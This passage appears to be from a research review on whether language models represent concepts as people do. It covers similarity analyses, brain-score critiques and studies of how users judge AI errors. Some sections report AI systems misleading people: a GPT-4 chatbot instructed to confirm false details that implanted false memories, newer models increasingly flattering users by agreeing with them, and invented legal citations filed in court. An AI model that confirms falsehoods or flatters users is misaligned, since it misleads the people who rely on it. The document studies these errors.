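When every pair has the same weight, this is ordinary RSA. Wu and Khosla illustrate the method with 20 artificial points in five groups. When two systems had the same arrangement within each group but placed the groups differently, the neighbourhood score was 1.00 for small neighbourhoods and the ordinary RSA score was 0.14. When the groups were in the same places but their members were shuffled, the neighbourhood score was −0.16 and the ordinary score was 0.93.

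The real models resembled the second case, though less extremely. On ordinary web text, the average score fell from about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences to about 0.31 when neighbourhoods contained the nearest 20% of sentences, and to about 0.10 when they contained the nearest 0.5%. The models' representations matched on broad differences between sentences, but much less on which of two similar sentences was closer to a third. Part of the fall may be statistical, because a narrow range of distances usually lowers a correlation, and because a pair could count as neighbours by being close in only one model.

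Counterfactual RSA tests what the agreement between two models depends on. Researchers build the first model's table of distances between sentences from the original sentences. For the second model, they measure the distance from each original sentence to altered versions of the others. If the score hardly falls, the agreement depended little on what the alteration changed.

Wu and Khosla found that changing who did what in a sentence, for example from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference in this test. This suggests that the models' agreement on such sentences came mostly from the words the sentences shared. Changing the logic of a sentence, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", cut the score from 0.43 to 0.18.

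Wu and Khosla averaged the activity over all the words in each sentence, which may have blurred the information about who advised whom, so their result doesn't show that the models can't distinguish a doctor from a president. Word order mattered to some extent in a separate test, where scrambling the words of one model's sentences lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing them lowered it only to 0.44.

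The agreement score between the two models was still 0.31 when both received lists of invented words with neither meaning nor grammar. Some of the agreement may therefore come from features such as spelling or length. A comparison between a model and people could have the same problem, so a score of 0.3 would be hard to interpret without a similar test.

### What a high score leaves open

A table of dissimilarities records the results of processing but not the steps that produced them. Two systems could place "dog" near "wolf" through different computations. For instance, a transformer with an exact record of earlier words and a person who remembers their gist could still represent similar relationships among the words in a text. A high similarity score therefore doesn't establish that the systems use the same algorithm.

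Nor does it show that they use the information in the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for simple networks with two layers of weights. The first layer, W₁, turns an input x into a representation, and the second, W₂, turns the representation into an answer:

answer = W₂W₁x

Suppose one unit represents size. Making its activity ten times stronger and its outgoing weights ten times weaker leaves every answer the same. But size now dominates the distances between items, so the old and new networks may look very different under RSA. In general, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, doesn't change the answers. Braun and colleagues arranged the representations of the items in the shape of an elephant while the network still did its task perfectly.

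Two networks with identical representations can do different things if their outgoing weights differ. One might sort animals by size and the other by how dangerous they are, but their representations would still get a perfect similarity score.

Braun and colleagues show that a network's representations are less arbitrary when it has to keep working despite small random changes to its weights, because they must then reflect its task. If two systems both have to tolerate such changes, a high similarity score may indicate that they have found similarly robust solutions, not just that their geometries match by chance. The proofs cover only simple linear networks, although simulations of more realistic networks gave similar results.

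*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function, but it uses a very strict definition of similarity, based on how well one can reconstruct the whole input from each representation. Two systems that meet this definition could support the same tasks but may still use the information differently. An ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA) score doesn't show whether two systems meet it.

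A high similarity score is even weaker evidence about a model's goals. A locksmith and a burglar may agree perfectly about which locks are alike and want different things from them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that human-like representations are a prerequisite for value alignment, meaning that a system can't act on human values without them. Even if they are right, a system could have human-like representations and still not act on human values.

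## Results of comparing representations with human judgements and brain recordings

Whether models and people seem to represent concepts alike depends heavily on the task researchers give them. The same model can match people well when it rates a word's meaning but poorly when it lists what the word brings to mind.

### Rating abstract words and describing them

Psychologists have tried to find out what gives abstract words such as "justice" and "theory" their meaning, since nobody can see or point to the things they name. In a 2018 study, people listed four properties for each of a set of abstract German words. Their instructions gave the example "hug, friends, joy, sun" for "sympathy". The psychologists sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and other internal states, social life, and word associations. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou,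 2026) gave 21 models the same task with 293 of the words in English.

| | Feelings and internal states | Word associations | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The last column shows whether people and a model gave the same kinds of property to the same words. For each of the four kinds, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated how often people and the model produced it across the 293 words, then averaged the correlations. The best of the 21 models reached only about 0.38, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models matched one another much more closely than they matched people.

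Models matched people much more closely when they rated words than when they listed properties. When models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to things such as colour, emotion and time, the best one had a correlation of 0.76 with people, against a ceiling of about 0.87. For a fairer comparison, Chlapanis and colleagues used only the 93 words and three kinds of property that both tasks covered. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how people and models arranged the words relative to one another. The average score was 0.49 for ratings and 0.10 for listed properties.

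So the models have much of the information about feelings that people use, but they don't use it in the same way when they answer freely. This looks more like a difference in performance than in competence. Boosting an internal feature linked to emotion made a small Gemma model list more feelings, which also suggests that it already had the information.

The difference was hard to remove. Asking for 12 properties instead of four helped little. Asking models to recall personal experiences of the concept made all three models in the table match people less well. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.27 to 0.34 but didn't help GPT-5.4. Post-training may partly explain the difference, since the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.45 and its chat version scored 0.36 on the same prompt.

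One weakness is that the people responded to German words and the models to English translations, while the ceiling compares Germans with other Germans. But a second experiment, with different words, participants and method of sorting the answers, gave almost the same result. The best models reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 between people.

### Senses, movement and training on images

How closely models' ratings match people's also depends on the question. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some questions, such as how exciting "flower" is, didn't mention a particular sense or movement. Others asked how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or through movements of the torso.

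For each question, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no sign of this for GPT-4 on any of the seven general questions, but GPT-4 did agree less on two of the six questions about the senses and three of the five about movement. The other three models agreed less on all eleven questions about the senses and movement.

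One would expect that pattern if models learn about flowers from what people write, because people often write about whether they like flowers and seldom about how they move their torsos near them. However, the human ratings came from published collections, which the models may have seen in training. The models' success on the general questions could therefore come partly from memorising the ratings, but memorisation alone wouldn't explain why they did worse on movement, since those ratings were public too.

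If language models' concepts differ from people's because the models lack sensory experience, training on images should reduce the difference. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, were closer to people on questions related to vision than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, but these models also differ in many other ways. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen3 models with versions of the same size that also accept images. In both pairs, the text-only model matched people's ratings better (0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair). These pairs may also differ in other ways, so it remains unclear whether training on images makes a model's concepts more like people's.

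### Figurative language

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, 211 students and several models rated sentences such as "Just bite the bullet" and "This food is gas" on 40 questions, including how sarcastic or sentimental each one was. The full set had 240 sentences, half of them altered to remove the idiom, joke or other special feature.

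The researchers measured agreement on the answers by averaging the ratings for each type of sentence and correlating the model's averages with people's. They measured agreement on structure using RSA, with distances between sentences based on the 40 ratings. They did this for two versions of the prompt, the second of which asked for a stricter format.

| Model | Answers, first prompt | Structure, first prompt | Answers, second prompt | Structure, second prompt |
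|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Agreement on the answers was higher than agreement on structure in every case except Llama's with the first prompt. The paper concludes that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true, because the researchers did not examine the models' internal representations and derived the "structure" from the same ratings as the answers. Averaging over a whole type of sentence also removes a lot of noise that remains in the distances between individual sentences, so agreement on structure would probably be lower even for a model with human-like concepts.

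The size of the shortfall is also uncertain, because the paper gives two ranges for structural agreement between groups of people, 0.95–1.00 in one place and 0.75–0.85 in another. If the lower range is right, GPT-4's 0.64 is at least three-quarters of the best possible score.

Newer and larger Gemma models didn't consistently do better. Gemma 4 31B was closer to people than Gemma 3 27B was on sarcasm and slang, but structural agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three Gemma models.

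### Objects and categories

Concrete objects are an easier test. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared odd-one-out choices by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 about the 1,854 objects in the THINGS collection. According to the summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they found a set of 66 dimensions that could account for each group's choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' arrangement of the objects was close to people's, and it also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) adds that models trained on images as well as text made choices more like people's.

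People often disagree about these choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from their disagreements that even a perfect model could predict only about 68% of the choices. Concepts taken from a language model predicted fewer. They differed from people's concepts most clearly on visual dimensions, which is unsurprising because the people had been looking at pictures.

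Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested broad and fine distinctions separately. They used classic psychology experiments in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. For each of more than 40 models, they had a program group the items by the vectors the model uses to represent them. The groups matched human categories far better than chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, higher than some models a hundred times its size.

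The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a bat is, for instance. For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. But these correlations came from static vectors, which represent a word before the model has processed any context, and a model could work out typicality in later layers.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a way of grouping n items by a cost with two parts:

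cost = [log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

Here n_c is the number of items in group c, and β is the weight on the second part. The first part measures how much information the groups give about which item is which. For eight animals, it is 1 bit with two groups of four and 3 bits with eight groups of one. The second part is high when a group contains very different items, and a good grouping keeps both parts low.

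The models' groupings had lower (more efficient) scores than people's categories, which Shani and colleagues take as a fundamental difference. They suggest that people keep "inefficient" concepts because the extra detail is useful. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. To compare categories, they had sorted the models' vectors with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups with small distances from the centre. If they used it here too, it was directly reducing the second part of the score, while nobody designed human categories such as "furniture" to reduce it.

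### Concept neurons

Word vectors may simply be a poor place to look for a model's concepts. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for individual neurons that respond to a concept. For "cat", they gave a model 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things. A neuron counted as an "expert" on cats if its activity was good enough at telling the two sets apart. They then measured the similarity of two concepts by the overlap between their experts:

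similarity = (neurons expert in both concepts) / (neurons expert in at least one)

If "cat" had 100 experts, "dog" had 100 and they shared 50, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these figures with people's ratings of 1,000 pairs of words. The correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 for Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. People's ratings correlated with one another at 0.84. When they used the models' final-layer word vectors instead, the highest correlation was 0.25. The abstract of a later version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* reports a closer match, as close as the one between people.

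The expert neurons also formed hierarchies. Of those that were experts on all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal", compared with less than 9% in either control.

The match is striking, and the researchers didn't fit the neurons to people's ratings. But another language model had written the sentences, and sentences about cats often mention dogs, so the overlap between neurons could partly reflect overlap between the texts. Comparing the sentences directly, without running them through the Pythia models, would show how much the neurons add.

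A close match with how people arrange concepts is also weak evidence that a model is capable. The largest Pythia model arranged concepts almost as people do, but averaged only 32% on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Training ingredients

Studdiford and colleagues tested which features of their 77 models predicted how well the models' choices about objects matched people's.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. Models with wider layers or longer context windows also matched people better. Model size and the amount of training text each predicted a better match on their own, but not once the analysis included the other features. Training on images made no difference on its own and predicted a slightly worse match in the full analysis.

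The result for instruction tuning seems to contradict Chlapanis and colleagues, whose two pretrained models matched people better than the chat versions did. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Studdiford and colleagues told the models to reply only with an item's name, and a pretrained model that doesn't reliably follow such an instruction will give noisy answers, whatever its concepts are like. Consistent with this, models that did well on a separate test of following instructions also tended to match people better. Instruction tuning may therefore improve the measurement of a model's concepts as much as the concepts themselves.

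The models also differed in many ways at once, so the study can't show what caused the match. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that training the same model with and without each ingredient would be a better test.

More capable models aren't always more human-like. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models that scored much lower on general tests. FastText did notably well, although it is far simpler and gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that often appear near it.

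### How models predict brain activity

Brain recordings offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's answers. In a typical study, a person lies in a scanner and listens to stories. Researchers run the same text through a language model and record the activity of one layer at each word. They combine the activity for the words spoken during each scan and allow several seconds for blood flow to respond. Then they fit a linear model to predict the brain recordings from the layer's activity, and get a brain score by testing its predictions on a story they held back.

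Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found that a small set of directions in a model's activity, each a weighted combination of its units, was enough to predict human brain activity. These weren't the directions in which the model's activity varied most. A model can therefore predict brain activity well because a small part of it resembles something in the brain, even if the rest is very different.

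### The early scores and their critics

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with several sets of brain recordings. On scans of people reading short passages, the best models predicted nearly 100% of the activity that was predictable given the noise. The scans were so noisy that a perfect score would have been a correlation of only about 0.32. Even models with random weights did fairly well, which seemed to suggest that the transformer's design is somewhat brain-like.

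In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed those scans. The original study had chosen its test sentences at random, so most came from passages whose other sentences had been used to set the weights. Because brain signals change slowly, neighbouring sentences produce similar scans regardless of their content. Under the same conditions, a signal that recorded only which sentences were close together in time predicted the scans better than the language models did.

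When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring sentences together in dividing the data, a sentence's length and position in the passage accounted for everything the random-weight models could predict. For the trained model GPT-2 XL, length, position and fixed word vectors explained most of the score, and the model's use of context added little. Hadidi and colleagues later reported that in other recordings, simple signals such as word position and the rate of speech predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did.

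Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to find sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in new participants. Every sentence was six words long and stood alone, so length and position can't explain the result. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, tested models at many points in their training on stricter versions of the comparison. The match with the brain improved as the models learned the rules of language, but it stayed well below the ceiling, so the near-perfect scores of 2021 no longer hold.

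The criticism therefore refutes the strongest early claim but not the whole idea, since training does give models information that helps predict brain activity. Much of this information seems to concern what individual words mean.

### Shared meaning between a speaker and listeners

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked which parts of a word's meaning models and people share. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories in Mandarin, then of 22 people listening to those stories. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and tracks activity much faster than scanners that measure blood flow.

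Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion, socialness and animacy (how alive something is). Hong and colleagues used the ratings to estimate the part of the speaker's brain activity that was related to meaning, then tested how well that part predicted the listeners' activity. They compared the models with people using the models' ratings, not their internal activity.

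Overall, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity as well as the human ratings did. GPT-3.5's ratings did as well as those of the newer models even though they were less like people's, so this overall score is too coarse to show whether a model represents meaning as people do.

Newer GPT models were closer to people than GPT-3.5 was in how the ten dimensions related to brain activity. Models differed most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness, and newer models were no closer to people on emotion. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn these aspects of meaning through their bodies and relationships, and that text can only partly replace this experience.

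The result for emotion calls for some caution. Raters scored emotion from very negative to very positive, and Hong and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 7, on which a neutral word got 4 and a horrifying one got close to 1. This scale makes it hard to detect a brain response that depends on how strong an emotion is, regardless of whether it is pleasant. The analysis also used only one speaker, and none of the models was recent.

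*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) compares people and models on a reasoning task, completing sequences of abstract patterns. Patterns that the models' middle layers represented as similar also tended to produce similar responses at the front of people's brains. The match was weaker for individual participants than for their average. A model could be highly accurate even if the patterns that were difficult for it differed from those that were difficult for people, so how human a model looks can depend on whether researchers compare accuracy, difficulty or representations.

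### Likenesses that hold across methods

Models resemble people most reliably in how they separate broad categories. They distinguish animals from vehicles, or furniture from birds, in their odd-one-out choices, word vectors and neurons. But FastText and other simple systems that learn which words occur together also do this well. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that models think like people, because it may come from the way people use words.

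Results on finer distinctions depend more on the method. Shani and colleagues found that word vectors agreed little with human judgements of typicality, while Fedzechkina and colleagues found that neurons agreed closely with human judgements of similarity. These results are compatible, because many of the word pairs in the second study could differ as broadly as "cat" and "car". Applying the neuron method to typicality ratings would show whether the fine detail is missing or just hard to find.

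Language models resemble people on emotion mainly when researchers ask about it directly. GPT-4 rated how exciting or pleasant words are much as people do, but the models in the property-listing study rarely mentioned feelings unprompted, and emotion was among the weakest results in the MEG study. Models differ from people more consistently on movement. Their ratings of it were less like people's, and when they listed sensations and movements, they often listed them for different words than people did.

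The better brain studies rule out the view that a model and a person have nothing in common, but none of the studies shows that the two process language by the same steps.

### The missing link to hallucination

Fedzechkina and colleagues cite hallucination and memorised solutions as behaviour that isn't human-like, and use them to motivate asking whether models' concepts match people's. They state that safe deployment requires such a match. They found a close match in their experiments, but didn't test either kind of error.

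No published study seems to have measured how human-like the representations of a set of models are and then tested whether models with less human-like representations hallucinate more or misapply more remembered solutions. This is a serious gap, because arguments that these errors show a different kind of thinking often depend on claims about representations.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) scored how strongly a model's activity at each layer favoured concepts that fit the context over competing ones. In a sentence about a river, for instance, "bank" should bring up water rather than money. Models hallucinated less when the score was higher, with a correlation of −0.86. The score compares the model's activity with the intended meaning of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model represents the prompt as a person would.

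Training a model to be more human-like does not by itself show whether it invents fewer facts. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's odd-one-out choices. The models' scores rose on one of two general tests of questions about images and fell slightly on the other, but neither test counts invented facts separately.

Three models appear in both the property-listing study and the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, which allows a rough check. The first two columns give the models' RSA scores on the 93 matched words.

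| Model | Match with people, listing properties | Match with people, rating | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.11 | 0.53 | 86% |

If poor alignment led to misapplied solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have the most human-like concepts. But its concepts were the least human-like of the three when the models listed properties, and ranked second when they gave ratings. These results show no sign of the expected pattern, though three models are too few to settle the question, and Gemini may have misapplied fewer solutions because it reasoned before answering.

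Greater similarity to people could even mean more errors of some kinds. Studdiford and Lupyan found that the models most like people on everyday problems made more mistakes than the best models, because they shared people's mistakes. However, this similarity concerns which questions they get wrong, not how they arrange concepts.

For many hallucinations, there is little reason to expect a link to how humanlike the model's representations are. A model could have the same concept of a birthday as a person does and still lack the date Adam Kalai was born. Whether it then invents one depends on how developers trained it to respond when it lacks the answer. A link is more plausible when a model confuses two similar things. If Gary Marcus is right that ChatGPT mixed him up with Gary Oswalt, the model may have represented the two men as more alike than a person who knew of both would.

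Researchers could test this by giving altered riddles and questions about obscure facts to the 77 models for which Studdiford and colleagues have alignment scores. They would have to account for model size and instruction tuning, which could affect both the alignment scores and the errors. A stronger test would change how close two people's names are in a model's representations, then count how often the model attributes one person's books to the other.

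## Studies of users: what happens when people expect human-like errors

People expect someone who can solve hard problems to solve easier ones in the same subject, and they are usually right. A parent who sees a tutor solve a hard equation, for example, will trust him to add up a bill. People also take fluent, specific answers as a sign of knowledge. If a language model's errors follow a different pattern, both habits will lead users to trust it when it is wrong.

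The first argument that human-like systems would be safer to deploy is that their errors would be easier to predict. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people badly misjudge how an AI system's performance carries over from one task to another, and that systems built on human thought processes would "fail better", in ways people could anticipate and correct. This argument holds only if users expect human-like errors and models that make such errors do less harm. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

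### Expecting models to find the same things hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT was about as likely to fail on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

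Next, 222 paid participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered a person's estimated chance of success by 6.5 points and ChatGPT's by 3.2. The correct adjustment was 10 points for a person and roughly zero for ChatGPT. So participants distinguished between the two, but not enough. They also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

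A second experiment tested whether experience corrects this. Its 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and after each choice learned whether their pick had succeeded. Dreyfuss and Raux selected the problems so that people did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard set (66% against 23%). Even so, 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both sets when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an anonymous "black box".

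The mistake had little effect on scores. On 20 problems, ten from each set, the AI alone would get about 13 right, while the best division of labour would get about 14. People might learn faster with more at stake. But the human-like presentation made people's expectations worse, which is a problem for the safety argument. A chatbot that talks like a person seems to lead users to expect human errors, whether or not it makes them.

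### Generalising from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, and could revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered another. Some of the models' failures would have surprised anyone used to judging people. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about who was playing where in a football team after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical question wrong.

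Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates, and used its predictions to simulate users of eight models. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it had at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. For users who required a 99% chance, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. They conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in them after seeing a few good answers.

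The numbers support that only weakly. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392, and at 90% GPT-4 still came first. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on how people expect a model to do on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people gave every model, good or bad, slightly over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. It is safer to conclude that people were about equally poor at predicting where any of the models would fail. The users were also simulated, so nobody actually relied on a model or was harmed by doing so.

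### Useless answers that seem reasonable

A third experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux involved real users and Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. They showed parents and expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey had answered the wrong question. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as unhelpful as advice on baby food, but a person could more easily make the mistake about installation.

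In the experiment, 451 participants saw reasonable errors like the first and 454 saw unreasonable ones like the second. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers equally useless. Trust fell 75% more after the unreasonable errors. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

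Most of Dewey's answers were good, so the parents who gave up on it were probably making a mistake. With a bad chatbot, giving up would protect them, and human-like errors would keep them using it. The result supports the claim that people expect human-like errors, but it counts against the claim that such errors are safer, because they made people more forgiving of answers that were just as useless.

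*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether an AI tool made its errors on easy or hard tasks, and had participants bid for the right to use it. The difficulty of the failed tasks mattered mainly to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replication, but it suggests that people who have heard how uneven these systems are may stop expecting them to make errors mostly on hard tasks, as humans do.

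### Confidence that users can't read

When people do see the answer, they are poor at telling whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The table shows how well the participants' estimates and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

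| Model | Model's confidence | People's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, which the first two models answered, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so a participant who expected ordinary performance would look overconfident. That doesn't explain why people could hardly tell the good answers from the bad ones. Longer explanations raised people's trust but didn't help them tell the answers apart.

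The researchers also had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

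So the models had usable information about their accuracy, but their explanations didn't include it. Fixing that doesn't require a more human-like model and might require a less human-like one, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, like people, grow more overconfident as questions get harder.

### A chatbot that strengthens false memories

In the witness-interview experiment, a model's errors and a person's errors reinforced each other. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and split them into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test without being questioned first. Each of the other three groups first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a scripted chatbot, or a GPT-4 chatbot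 that commented on their answers.

One misleading question was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. If a participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot confirmed the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants later remembered as real.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
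|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

One participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported seeing one.

Chan and colleagues had instructed the model to confirm the false details, so these weren't spontaneous hallucinations. The experiment also can't show that chatbots strengthen false memories more than people do, because it had no human interviewer giving the same feedback, and earlier research had found that confirmation from an interviewer strengthens false memories too. It does show that, after the conversation, a user may remember a model's false statement as something she saw.

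Outside the laboratory, a model is most likely to mislead users by agreeing with their mistaken memories. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, Gubailovsky's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever made up references but had become more likely to agree with users.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions dealing with such material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It includes others besides lawyers and people representing themselves. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order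 in a case involving fabricated authorities, and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on sources that didn't exist.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though he also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database therefore misses every fake citation that nobody noticed or that the judge did not mention. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is fairly small.

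The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total at the end of December 2025 as 712, so more than 200 older cases must have been found since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

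Counts of court cases involving fake citations also don't show who is most careless. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his 100 British entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, but he warns that these shares aren't comparative error rates and that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. A systematic search can find far more fake citations than a list of court decisions. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented.

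We can only guess why people believed the fake cases. They may have applied a rule of thumb that they use with people. If a colleague gives a case name with a volume and page number, she has probably looked it up, but a model can produce the same details for a case that never existed. Haste could also explain the mistake, and court records rarely contain enough information to distinguish between the two explanations.

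### Experience, retrieval and checking

One reply to the safety argument is that users learn a model's weaknesses as they go, and they do under good conditions. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. Reliance fell to about chance (21%) only when people started out very confident and also received feedback that the assistant was unhelpful. Fixed written hints produced the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to conversation with a model.

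Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject usually has neither the confidence nor the feedback. Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, call this a paradox, because users can be sure they aren't being misled only if they already know the answer. Knowing about the risk in general isn't enough either. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed quotations that didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases.

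The other reply is that developers and users can reduce the harm without making models more human-like. Retrieval, in which a model consults documents before answering, helps only partly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. Models can also decline to answer, but in an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% this way would mean withholding over half of its correct answers.

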